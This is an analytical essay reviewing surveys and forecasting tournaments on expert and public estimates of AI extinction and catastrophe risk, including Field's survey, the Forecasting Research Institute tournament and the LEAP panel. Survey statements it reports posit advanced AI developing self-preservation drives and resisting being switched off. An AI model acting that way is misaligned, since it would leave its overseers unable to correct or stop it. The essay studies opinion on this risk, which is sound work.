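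Respondents also rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field took the statements from objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews. The answers formed two clusters, though one person can hold opinions from both. One is the view that AI is a controllable tool, that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. The other is the view that AI is an uncontrollable agent, that advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People who leaned towards the tool view wanted AGI sooner and knew fewer of the safety terms.

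| Statement (mean agreement, 1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
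| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Academics and industry staff were close to neutral on whether people overstate the risks, so their difference from the safety researchers reflects the safety researchers' certainty more than their own scepticism. Overall, 43% of respondents agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both.

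The last row of the table fits poorly with the theory that people are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. Self-preservation is the standard example of instrumental convergence, yet the three groups barely differed on whether it will emerge. About half of all respondents expected it, although most of them hardly knew the term "instrumental convergence". People can evidently accept the idea without knowing the term or thinking that catastrophe is likely. The groups differed much more on how far away AGI is and whether anyone could switch it off.

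### How far the numbers can be trusted

Field's sample included very few safety researchers. He reports that his 111 respondents were 66.3% academics, 16.3% industry staff, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% others, but these shares can't describe 111 people, because no whole number out of 111 comes to 9.3%. They fit 86 people exactly, divided into 57, 14, 8 and 7. The means for safety researchers suggest that there were only seven in that group, because all nine means, including the 1.57, are consistent with seven whole-number answers but not with eight. These counts are inferred from the published figures, and Field does not report them.

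Seven safety researchers are enough to show a gap this large. If an eighth had strongly agreed that the risks are overstated, the group's mean would have risen only from 1.57 to 2.00, still far below the academics' 3.27. The bigger problem is that most of the seven had been through the ERA fellowship, where Field carried out the study with ERA funding. Their answers may represent that programme's fellows better than safety researchers in general.

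Field reports a correlation of −0.23, on a scale from −1 to 1, between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, about 5%, so knowing the term barely helps predict an individual's view. If we guessed the average answer for everyone, our typical error would be 1.19 points on the five-point scale. Adjusting each guess for how well the person knew the term would reduce the error to about 1.16. Field nevertheless concludes that lack of familiarity "strongly correlated" with lower concern. With only 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.40 to −0.05 because of chance alone.

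Even this weak correlation may come largely from the safety researchers, who know the term and reject the statement. If the sample of 86 included seven safety researchers who scored two points higher on familiarity than everyone else, and the standard deviation of familiarity scores was 1.3, those seven alone would produce a correlation of about −0.16. This would be true even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's opinion. Field does not report the correlation with the safety researchers excluded.

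Another of his results holds up slightly better under a similar check. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their answers to that question added up to only nine. If all seven knew the term, leaving them out raises the 15% to slightly more than 20%. That is still about half of 41%, but it amounts to three or four people.

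In the much larger survey by Grace and colleagues, concern was also only modestly higher among respondents who had thought more about the issue. The median extinction estimate was 9% among those who had thought a lot or a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and 5% among those who had thought little about them.

One table in their paper shows a much larger gap, with 71% of the people who had thought more giving an extremely bad outcome over a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. The figures can't be right as printed. The two groups together would include about 1,000 researchers who gave it over 10%, nearly all of the 38% in the full sample who did, leaving almost none among the 970 or so people in between. The table lists 41% next to the 71%, for extremely good outcomes. If the two were accidentally swapped, the shares giving a bad outcome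 more than 10% would be 41% and 34%, which are both close to the overall 38%. The swap is a guess, but it also fits the small differences elsewhere in the paper.

### Does learning the arguments raise concern?

A correlation between knowledge and concern doesn't show that one causes the other, so Field ran an experiment. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three warned about dangerous technology: one by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who describes a dramatic near future. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that didn't discuss AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field found no statistically significant effect.

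The experiment was too small to settle much. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, and with groups that small, an effect of a quarter or even half a point would usually go undetected. The reading also took less than five minutes, and someone it failed to persuade might be convinced by a month of study. Many respondents had probably seen the general argument already.

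A longer encounter with the arguments did change people's views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, describes an event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for about an hour that advanced AI threatens human extinction, and Kestin put counterarguments to him. They matched the before-and-after survey answers of 89 people.

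| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers' answers fit the idea that hearing the arguments raises concern. So does the small change among people who knew the subject well, since they would have heard most of the arguments before. But the study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and people who have just listened to a speaker may give the answer the speaker wanted. Soares, who gave the talk, was also one of the two people studying its effect. Nobody checked whether the newcomers still held their new estimates a month later.

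The answers from before the event fit the learning explanation less well. People who knew the arguments well did not start with significantly higher estimates than people who had barely heard of them, although one would expect a gap if study steadily raised concern. Self-selection may have hidden this gap, however, because the newcomers who came were probably more worried than newcomers in general.

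Taking a class in AI also seems to be associated with concern about extinction risk. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) found that about 40% of students agreed with the scientists' May 2023 statement on extinction risk. Students who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely to agree, and the difference was statistically significant. The class may have changed their minds, or students who already took powerful AI seriously may have been more likely to enrol.

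### Who chooses to work on safety

Few people would spend their careers preventing a disaster they thought impossible. This alone could make concern about extinction common among AI safety specialists, even if studying the arguments never changed anyone's opinion.

Suppose 1,000 people start careers in machine learning, and 200 of them are already concerned about extinction. Twenty of the concerned people (10%) go into AI safety. Four of the other 800 (0.5%) also do, perhaps because they like the technical problems. The safety field then has 24 members, 83% of whom are concerned, compared with 18% of the 976 people who stay in ordinary machine learning. A survey would find a large gap between the groups even though nobody had changed their mind.

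The same process can create a link between familiarity and concern. Suppose that everyone who joins the safety field learns what instrumental convergence means, and that 15% of other people learn it too, with concerned and unconcerned people equally likely to do so. About 28% of those who know the term will then be concerned, compared with 18% of those who don't, even though nobody became concerned by learning it.

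The result depends heavily on how much more likely concerned people are to join the safety field. In the example they are twenty times as likely. If they were only four times as likely, half the field would be concerned. Nobody has measured the true ratio, so the example shows only that selection could produce most of the gap. Grace and colleagues give the same warning about their own result. They presume that thinking more about a topic improves predictions about it, but point out that people may think about it more because they are concerned.

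Selection also affects who builds AI. People who believe that AGI is likely to kill everyone may refuse to help build it, so those who do build it will tend to think the danger is small or manageable. Kestin and Soares mention this as a possible reason why AI researchers' estimates could be too low. It would be inconsistent to discount safety specialists' views because they chose their field while treating machine-learning researchers as a neutral sample.

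Selection also doesn't show that the arguments are wrong. Engineers who suspect that a bridge is unsafe are more likely to volunteer to inspect it, so their suspicions afterwards aren't independent evidence of a fault. But a photograph of a crack would be evidence whatever their reasons for volunteering. Similarly, the 83% in the example is little evidence about the danger, because the members were concerned before they began their research. Their arguments and experiments still have to be judged on their merits.

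### A shared community

People who work on AI safety often read the same websites, attend the same meetings and know one another socially. Newcomers could learn both the vocabulary and high estimates of the risk from this community, so knowing the terms could correlate with high estimates without causing them. Several details of Field's survey fit this explanation. The phrase "coherent extrapolated volition" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book behind the Harvard talk with Soares, and Field took his definition of AGI from Bensinger. Knowing such terms may reflect a person's social circle as much as how carefully they have studied the risk. Field's scale can't be used to separate the two, because respondents rated their own knowledge and nobody tested it.

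Bensinger's survey is better evidence because everyone he invited worked on long-term AI risk, so nearly all of them must have known the main arguments. Yet one respondent answered about 2% to both questions, while the MIRI staff averaged 80%. People who know the arguments can therefore reach very different levels of concern, including low ones. Where a person worked predicted their answer much better than familiarity with the arguments did, though only five respondents were from MIRI.

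That pattern suggests that colleagues influence each other, but selection on a smaller scale could also explain it. A very pessimistic researcher would be more likely to apply to MIRI, and MIRI might be more likely to hire them. Funding and jobs could strengthen either process, since most funders and employers in the field also take the risk seriously.

### A study that could separate the explanations

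All of these studies except the two short before-and-after tests observed people only once, after they had chosen what to read and where to work. To find out whether people's views came before or after those choices, researchers would need to reach people at the start of a doctorate or a first job in machine learning and question them every year for perhaps five years. Each time they would ask for the same probability, with the same definition and deadline. They would give participants a short test on the arguments instead of relying on self-rated familiarity, and record who their friends and colleagues were. They would also have to keep in touch with people who left the field, since surveys of specialists miss those who studied the arguments and lost interest.

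| If the main cause is | The yearly answers should show |
|---|---|
| Learning the arguments | Estimates rising after study, even among people who began unconcerned and have no friends in the field |
| Selection | High estimates before any study or safety job, and little change afterwards |
| A shared community | Estimates moving towards those of new colleagues, up or down, and drifting back when a person leaves |

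Observation alone would still leave doubt about whether reading the arguments makes people concerned, because people who are about to become concerned might start reading for that reason. It would help to include an experiment in which half of a group of volunteers take a term-long course on the arguments for and against extinction risk, working alone, while the other half take an equally long course on something else. Reliably detecting a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation would require about 250 people in each half. Researchers could test the effect of community with safety fellowships that have more good applicants than places. If the organisers drew lots among the applicants they found equally strong, winners and losers would have started out equally concerned on average, and any later difference would come from the fellowship. Comparing that difference with the effect of the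 solitary course would give a rough idea of how much community adds to the effect of the arguments.

The main practical problem would be sample size. At the rates in the example above, only 24 of every 1,000 newcomers to machine learning become safety specialists, so following 200 specialists would require starting with more than 8,000 newcomers or deliberately recruiting extra applicants to safety programmes. It is feasible, however, to survey the same people again. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or Baobao Zhang's 2019 survey, and gave those who took part the questions they had answered before, to compare their views over time.

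## Skilled forecasters and experts from other fields

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters, AI experts and specialists in other dangers answered the same questions and debated them for months. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. When the institute checked the first short-term forecasts three years later, superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy was almost unrelated to their estimate of extinction risk.

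### How the tournament worked

In spring 2022 the organisers advertised for people who had studied existential risk, formally or informally, and could spend at least three hours a week on forecasting for three or four months. They offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Two analysts independently classified the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar reverses these figures, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80.) About 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

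The tournament had 59 questions, many of which covered several dates. Participants first answered alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they then joined separate online groups for superforecasters and experts, and could revise their answers after a discussion. Later, superforecasters and experts worked in mixed teams, and each team wrote a summary of its main arguments. Most people spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

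The organisers could pay for accuracy on questions that would be answered in a year or two. They also gave prizes for good explanations to encourage participants to share their best arguments. For dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own estimates and were scored on how well they predicted the estimates of the superforecasters and the experts.

Suppose a superforecaster privately puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and predicts that the median estimate will be 0.5% among superforecasters and 2% among experts. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%, so she would score well, and her own estimate would not affect her score.

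People who scored well on this measure gave lower estimates of extinction. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. If the method identifies good judges, these results favour the low estimates. But superforecasters beat experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may know one another's opinions, since they are a small community who often discuss forecasts. People also tend to assume that others agree with them, which would help anyone with a low estimate to predict a group whose estimates were low.

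### What each group estimated

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Global catastrophe from AI by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Global catastrophe from AI by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
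| Global catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |

In relative terms, the two groups disagree most about the near future. This pattern continued in the survey after the tournament, where superforecasters gave a median 3% chance of extinction by 2200, assuming AGI arrives by 2070, and AI experts gave 7%.

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director at one point gives slightly different AI extinction estimates of 6% and 1%. Those are the medians for extinction from any cause, given by all the experts and the superforecasters respectively.

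Superforecasters gave low estimates of extinction from AI but still treated the risk as a priority. Participants divided an imaginary extra $10,000, and then the time of 100 new researchers, among different dangers. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share each time. Superforecasters put AI second, after nuclear weapons, only in the survey after the tournament, when they divided $50 billion in an imaginary world with no existing spending on catastrophes. A superforecaster and an AI expert could therefore agree about where extra money should go while their estimates of extinction differed by a factor of eight.

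The experts from other fields seem to have fallen between the superforecasters and the AI experts. The 163 people who estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 included 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts. The other 46 included 14 nuclear experts and 15 general existential-risk researchers, with the rest mostly from biosecurity and climate. The median of all nonzero answers was 1%. If a third of the superforecasters and five sixths of the AI experts answered 1% or more, then about half of these 46 must have too, so their typical answer would be close to 1%. The two fractions are guesses, and the calculation can't show whether, for example, nuclear and climate experts differed.

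The institute also surveyed college graduates with no special knowledge of the subject. Their median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, much closer to the AI experts' answer than to the superforecasters'. This adds little support for the experts' answer, because the graduates' answers about extinction were far lower when the institute changed the format and gave examples of rare events.

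### Were the AI experts more worried only about AI?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons. The AI experts, who gave high estimates for AI, were therefore probably above average on other dangers too, although a correlation across all participants doesn't prove this for one group. If their high AI estimates came from what they know about AI, they should stand out less on other dangers, so the correlation suggests that part of their concern about AI reflects a more general view of how fragile the world is.

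Experts in nuclear war also rated the risk from their own subject much higher than superforecasters did. Their median estimate for extinction from nuclear war by 2100, which a reader quotes in the discussion of the announcement, was 0.55%, compared with 0.074% among superforecasters. The experts' median was 7.4 times the superforecasters' median, close to the ratio of 7.9 for AI. The gap in percentage points was widest on AI, mainly because both groups thought AI more likely to cause extinction.

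The two groups' estimates were closer where they had history to go on. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, gives the example of a natural pandemic of a size that, judging by past centuries, has roughly a 20% chance of happening by 2100. Experts gave it 8% and superforecasters 4%, so the gap was twofold rather than eightfold. The post argues that both estimates are reasonable readings of the historical record, given improvements in medicine.

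Who agreed to take part probably explains some of the general difference between the groups. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a serious threat. The study's organisers also advertised on its online forum. Some of the gap may therefore reflect involvement in the movement rather than knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting.

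Expertise in AI was also uneven. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster and was more worried than most of the others, thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he met. *The Extinction Tournament* quotes him as saying he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He saw only a small fraction of the participants, so he may have missed some. His account is still a reason not to treat the 3% as the view of people who build AI systems.

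### The gap compared with the spread

Seven of the 163 people, six of them superforecasters, gave extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of exactly zero. A later reanalysis of the individual answers left these seven out and found a 5th percentile of about 0.0001% and a 95th percentile of about 37%. The 95th percentile is nearly 400,000 times the 5th, while the medians of superforecasters and AI experts differ by a factor of only eight.

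If the answers in each group follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with that overall spread, a randomly chosen AI expert would give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen superforecaster roughly 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical. The real answers have a long tail of tiny numbers and are more tightly bunched above the median, so the true share could be nearer 75%. Knowing which group people belong to therefore helps, but one would still often guess wrong about which of two people is more worried.

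Much of the spread comes from extremely low answers, which were rarer among the AI experts. Apart from two outliers, the experts' answers were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty, so experts with similar credentials held views that would lead to very different policies.

### Why debate changed so few minds

Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. Some participants blame the format. McCluskey thought the organisers spread the discussion too thinly by asking everyone to work on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraging them to look at more. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Other participants, commenting on the announcement, describe teams of a dozen mostly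 anonymous usernames, hurried notes and replies that took more than a week to arrive. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

More time would probably not have produced agreement. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that 22 people in a later collaboration on AI risk spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood one another's arguments, but their views still hardly converged.

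Karger and colleagues propose a psychological explanation in their peer-reviewed paper. When people know that events will soon prove them right or wrong, they have a reason to look for evidence against their own opinion. When they forecast for 2100, they lack that reason and may look mainly for confirmation. As evidence, Karger and colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

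This evidence is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it. Someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only after it surpasses people would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. That expectation less easily explains overestimating other people's concern, but this is a mistake about other people, not necessarily about AI. The pattern also concerns only one side, so it doesn't explain why superforecasters were equally hard to persuade.

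According to McCluskey, many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had ended in disappointment before. An AI expert could reply that past failed predictions are weak evidence about a particular technology. The tournament ended on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so neither side could point to an event that settled the matter. The institute went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and they mostly kept their earlier views. Over roughly the same year, users of the forecasting website Metaculus raised their estimate of the probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI from 6% to 15%.

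The Harvard debate in 2026 had a much larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate rose from 50% to 70% in one evening, with newcomers moving most. If *The Extinction Tournament* is right, many of the tournament's participants had also heard few of the arguments before, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain why the Harvard audience moved. The Harvard audience had chosen to hear a well-known advocate, whereas the superforecasters heard the arguments from other contestants. The superforecasters had also discussed the questions among themselves first, which may have hardened their opinions. One participant suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

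### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasts (counting each date separately) that had come due by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields had almost identical scores. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

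The groups tied overall but differed clearly on AI. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's September 2025 summary, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
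| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than the experts. In each row, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. All four results depend on language models having improved faster than people expected, so they are better treated as little more than one observation, which favours the experts' view of AI progress by perhaps three or four to one. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that would treat the results as independent tests.

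On the climate questions, by contrast, superforecasters were more accurate than experts. Producing hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts had therefore expected faster technological change than superforecasters in both fields, but were more accurate only on AI. Their accuracy there may partly reflect a general tendency among specialists to expect rapid progress in their own field.

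Individual forecasters in every group were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the existing trend. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between the groups, but the median still did not beat the trend formula.

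Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress by much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that median forecasts were about right for two AI tests and fairly close for two others. Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, was the only one where the median was too low by as much as 20 percentage points. Some respondents' explanations showed that they had not extended the existing trend, a mistake the trend formula avoids.

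The institute also compared each participant's short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. In the public sample, by contrast, more accurate people tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. This may be because people who are careless with probabilities give numbers that are too high for any rare event. That difference would largely disappear among superforecasters and experts, who handle probabilities better.

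### What a short-term record says about extinction

Superforecasters' record is a reason to take their views seriously, and Hadshar suggests they may also be less prone to groupthink than specialists. But they built that record mainly on political and economic questions that resolved within about two years. It includes few questions about technology, even fewer about the distant future, and none about unprecedented events.

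A forecasting record could in principle test how well people judge very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 3% chance, and another gives each 0.38%. The chance that none happens is about 5% under the first forecaster's estimates and 68% under the second's, so if none does, the evidence favours the second by about 14 to 1. But human extinction offers only one trial, and survival to 2100 would be almost equally likely under both groups' medians.

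Skilled forecasters don't always give low estimates either. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that Samotsvety, a team with an excellent record in forecasting contests, gives higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. This is only one example, and the commenter admitted to being more worried than average and so more likely to notice it. But it is a reason not to treat 0.38% as the answer that good forecasting produces.

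Short-term results are relevant to the assumptions behind a long-term estimate. A person who thinks extinction is unlikely mainly because AI improves slowly should raise their estimate if it improves faster than they expected. Superforecasters' answers suggest that the increase would be modest. Among those who took the survey after the tournament, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% when they assumed that AGI would exist by 2070. Even if fast progress persuaded them that AGI was coming, most would still give lower estimates than the AI experts unless they also changed their minds about what AGI would do.

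The next large group of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median forecast was 1% and the experts' was 9%. If he says so, the result will favour the experts on the timing of AGI by nine to one, while otherwise it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

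## Policy, economics and security specialists, and the public

Three surveys from 2025 and 2026 included groups that earlier studies mostly missed, such as economists, policy researchers and national-security officials. They found little evidence that these professions see AI very differently from computer scientists. But the evidence is indirect, because the published comparison between professions covers the pace of AI progress, and the questions about disasters use thresholds far below extinction.

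### A panel of prominent experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. LEAP surveys the same people every month and is due to run for at least three years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they chose the 339 experts as the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part.

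The LEAP team invited highly cited computer scientists, leading economists, staff of well-funded AI companies, and researchers at institutions that lead the debate on AI policy. It also invited the people on *TIME* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the 100 most influential people in AI. LEAP therefore selects partly for public profile, whereas AI Impacts invites anyone with a recent paper at a leading venue.

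| Field | People on the full list | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

These rows add up to only 280 of the 339 experts. The others may have joined through recommendations, which led to 172 more invitations.

Policy specialists were about three times as likely to take part as industry staff. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers so that the panel resembled their original list of candidates in observable characteristics, and their main conclusions didn't change. But weighting can't remove non-response bias that comes from people's opinions.

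The categories also describe people's current jobs, not their training. A computer scientist who now works at a think tank counts as a policy specialist, so the groups are probably more alike than the professions they are named after.

### Agreement about progress

The first three surveys covered subjects such as AI's use at work, its electricity consumption and its contribution to science. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the four types of expert were small and rarely statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed too, although the experts tended to expect slightly more progress. The median expert expected much slower progress than AI company leaders do.

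Individual experts still disagreed widely. On many questions they gave a range as well as a best guess, so the team could separate each person's own uncertainty from disagreement between people. These two sources each accounted for about half of the total variation. Because the professions' medians were so close, most of the disagreement between people was probably within professions.

With about 60 people in each group, a statistical test would usually miss a gap like the one in the earlier example, where the economist gave a higher answer than the engineer in 58% of pairs. The share would have to be about 65% for the test to detect the gap reliably. LEAP is therefore good evidence against large gaps between professions on AI progress, but weaker evidence against small ones.

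It is much weaker evidence about extinction, which these questions did not cover. In the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, Connacher Murphy said that the institute usually studies risk in separate projects, with people who know the particular danger well, but that it would include some risk questions in later surveys.

People who agree about AI progress can still disagree about its consequences. After the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was six times the superforecasters', even when both groups assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. An economist and a computer scientist could expect the same AI systems in 2040 but disagree about whether anyone could control them.

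### The panel's forecasts of catastrophe

LEAP's ninth survey wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and did include catastrophic risk. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe in each of two imagined futures, using the tournament's threshold of more than 10% of people dying within five years. In the slow future, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians.

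| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Changing the assumption about AI progress multiplied the median estimate for 2100 by five. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts' median estimate for the same kind of catastrophe was five to six times the superforecasters'. So two economists who disagree about how fast AI will improve could differ about as much as a typical AI expert and a typical superforecaster did.

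In 2025 the average LEAP expert gave a 28% chance of slow progress, 49% of moderate progress and 23% of rapid progress. If the risk in the moderate case is between 2% and 10%, the overall chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is roughly 4% to 8%. This calculation mixes averages with medians, and the experts may have changed their expectations since 2025.

LEAP's experts therefore seem to fall between the tournament's superforecasters (2.13%) and its AI experts (12%). This could be because the tournament attracted unusually worried AI experts. But LEAP also includes economists and people in other professions, and its members answered almost four years later, so their estimate may be lower than that of the tournament's AI experts for reasons unrelated to how either group was recruited.

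The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives a single median for all the experts' catastrophe forecasts, so it doesn't show whether economists and policy specialists answered differently from computer scientists. It also omits the superforecasters' median, so readers can't tell from it whether the gap seen in 2022 has narrowed.

Some of the experts' disagreement was about what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI. They also estimated the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk this century to AI if it progresses rapidly, and roughly 30% if it progresses slowly. People who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming part of every way a catastrophe could happen. Others considered the dangers that don't depend on AI substantial. If a government starts a nuclear war after trusting a faulty AI warning system, one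 expert might blame AI and another nuclear weapons, even if they agree on how likely the war is.

### Smaller disasters and the public

Respondents in the ninth wave also estimated the probability of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

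This event is far smaller than extinction, since a single airliner crash could kill more than 50 people. The forecasters most often expected it to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Superforecasters gave it a slightly higher probability than experts did, although in 2022 their median for extinction from AI was an eighth of the AI experts' median. Their low extinction estimates evidently don't come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

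According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some forecasters thought that warning events would lead governments to impose protections before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. A smaller disaster could be such a warning, so someone who reasons this way can give a high probability to AI killing 50 people and a very low one to it killing 800 million.

The public's lower figure partly fits its lower expectations of AI. Members of the public predicted that AI would assist with 10% of American working hours by 2030, while experts predicted 18%. The public also gave a 22% chance that AI would prove at least as important as the printing press, compared with the experts' 32%. But knowing which group someone belongs to doesn't predict their individual forecasts very well. On questions closely tied to AI's abilities and effects, Murphy and colleagues found that, in a random pairing of an expert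 and a member of the public, the expert was 16% more likely than chance to predict faster progress. If chance means 50%, the expert expected faster progress in about 58% of pairs.

Members of the public are more pessimistic than experts about some everyday effects of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a report on the previous wave, 73% of experts but 49% of the public expected AI to make people better at solving problems. About two thirds of each group expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships.

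The college graduates whom the institute surveyed alongside its 2022 tournament gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100, about five times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Yet in LEAP, the public's estimate for an event with 50 deaths was 35%, half the superforecasters' 70%. The samples, years and deadlines differ, but both results may arise because people who rarely work with probabilities don't adjust their answers enough between a fairly likely event and a remote one. The superforecasters' estimate for the 50-death event was more than 180 times their estimate for extinction, while the public's was less than 20 times the graduates' estimate for extinction.

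Whether the public is more worried than the experts depends on the question asked. Ordinary people are less worried than forecasters about AI disasters but more worried about extinction.

### National-security professionals

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed national-security professionals between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports on 111 respondents, including civilian officials, military officers, and academic and technical experts. Of these, 87% work or have worked for the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience. More than 93% had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy, so they represent officials who think about AI more than the profession as a whole.

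The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, supported the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute was a partner, and two of the four authors work there.

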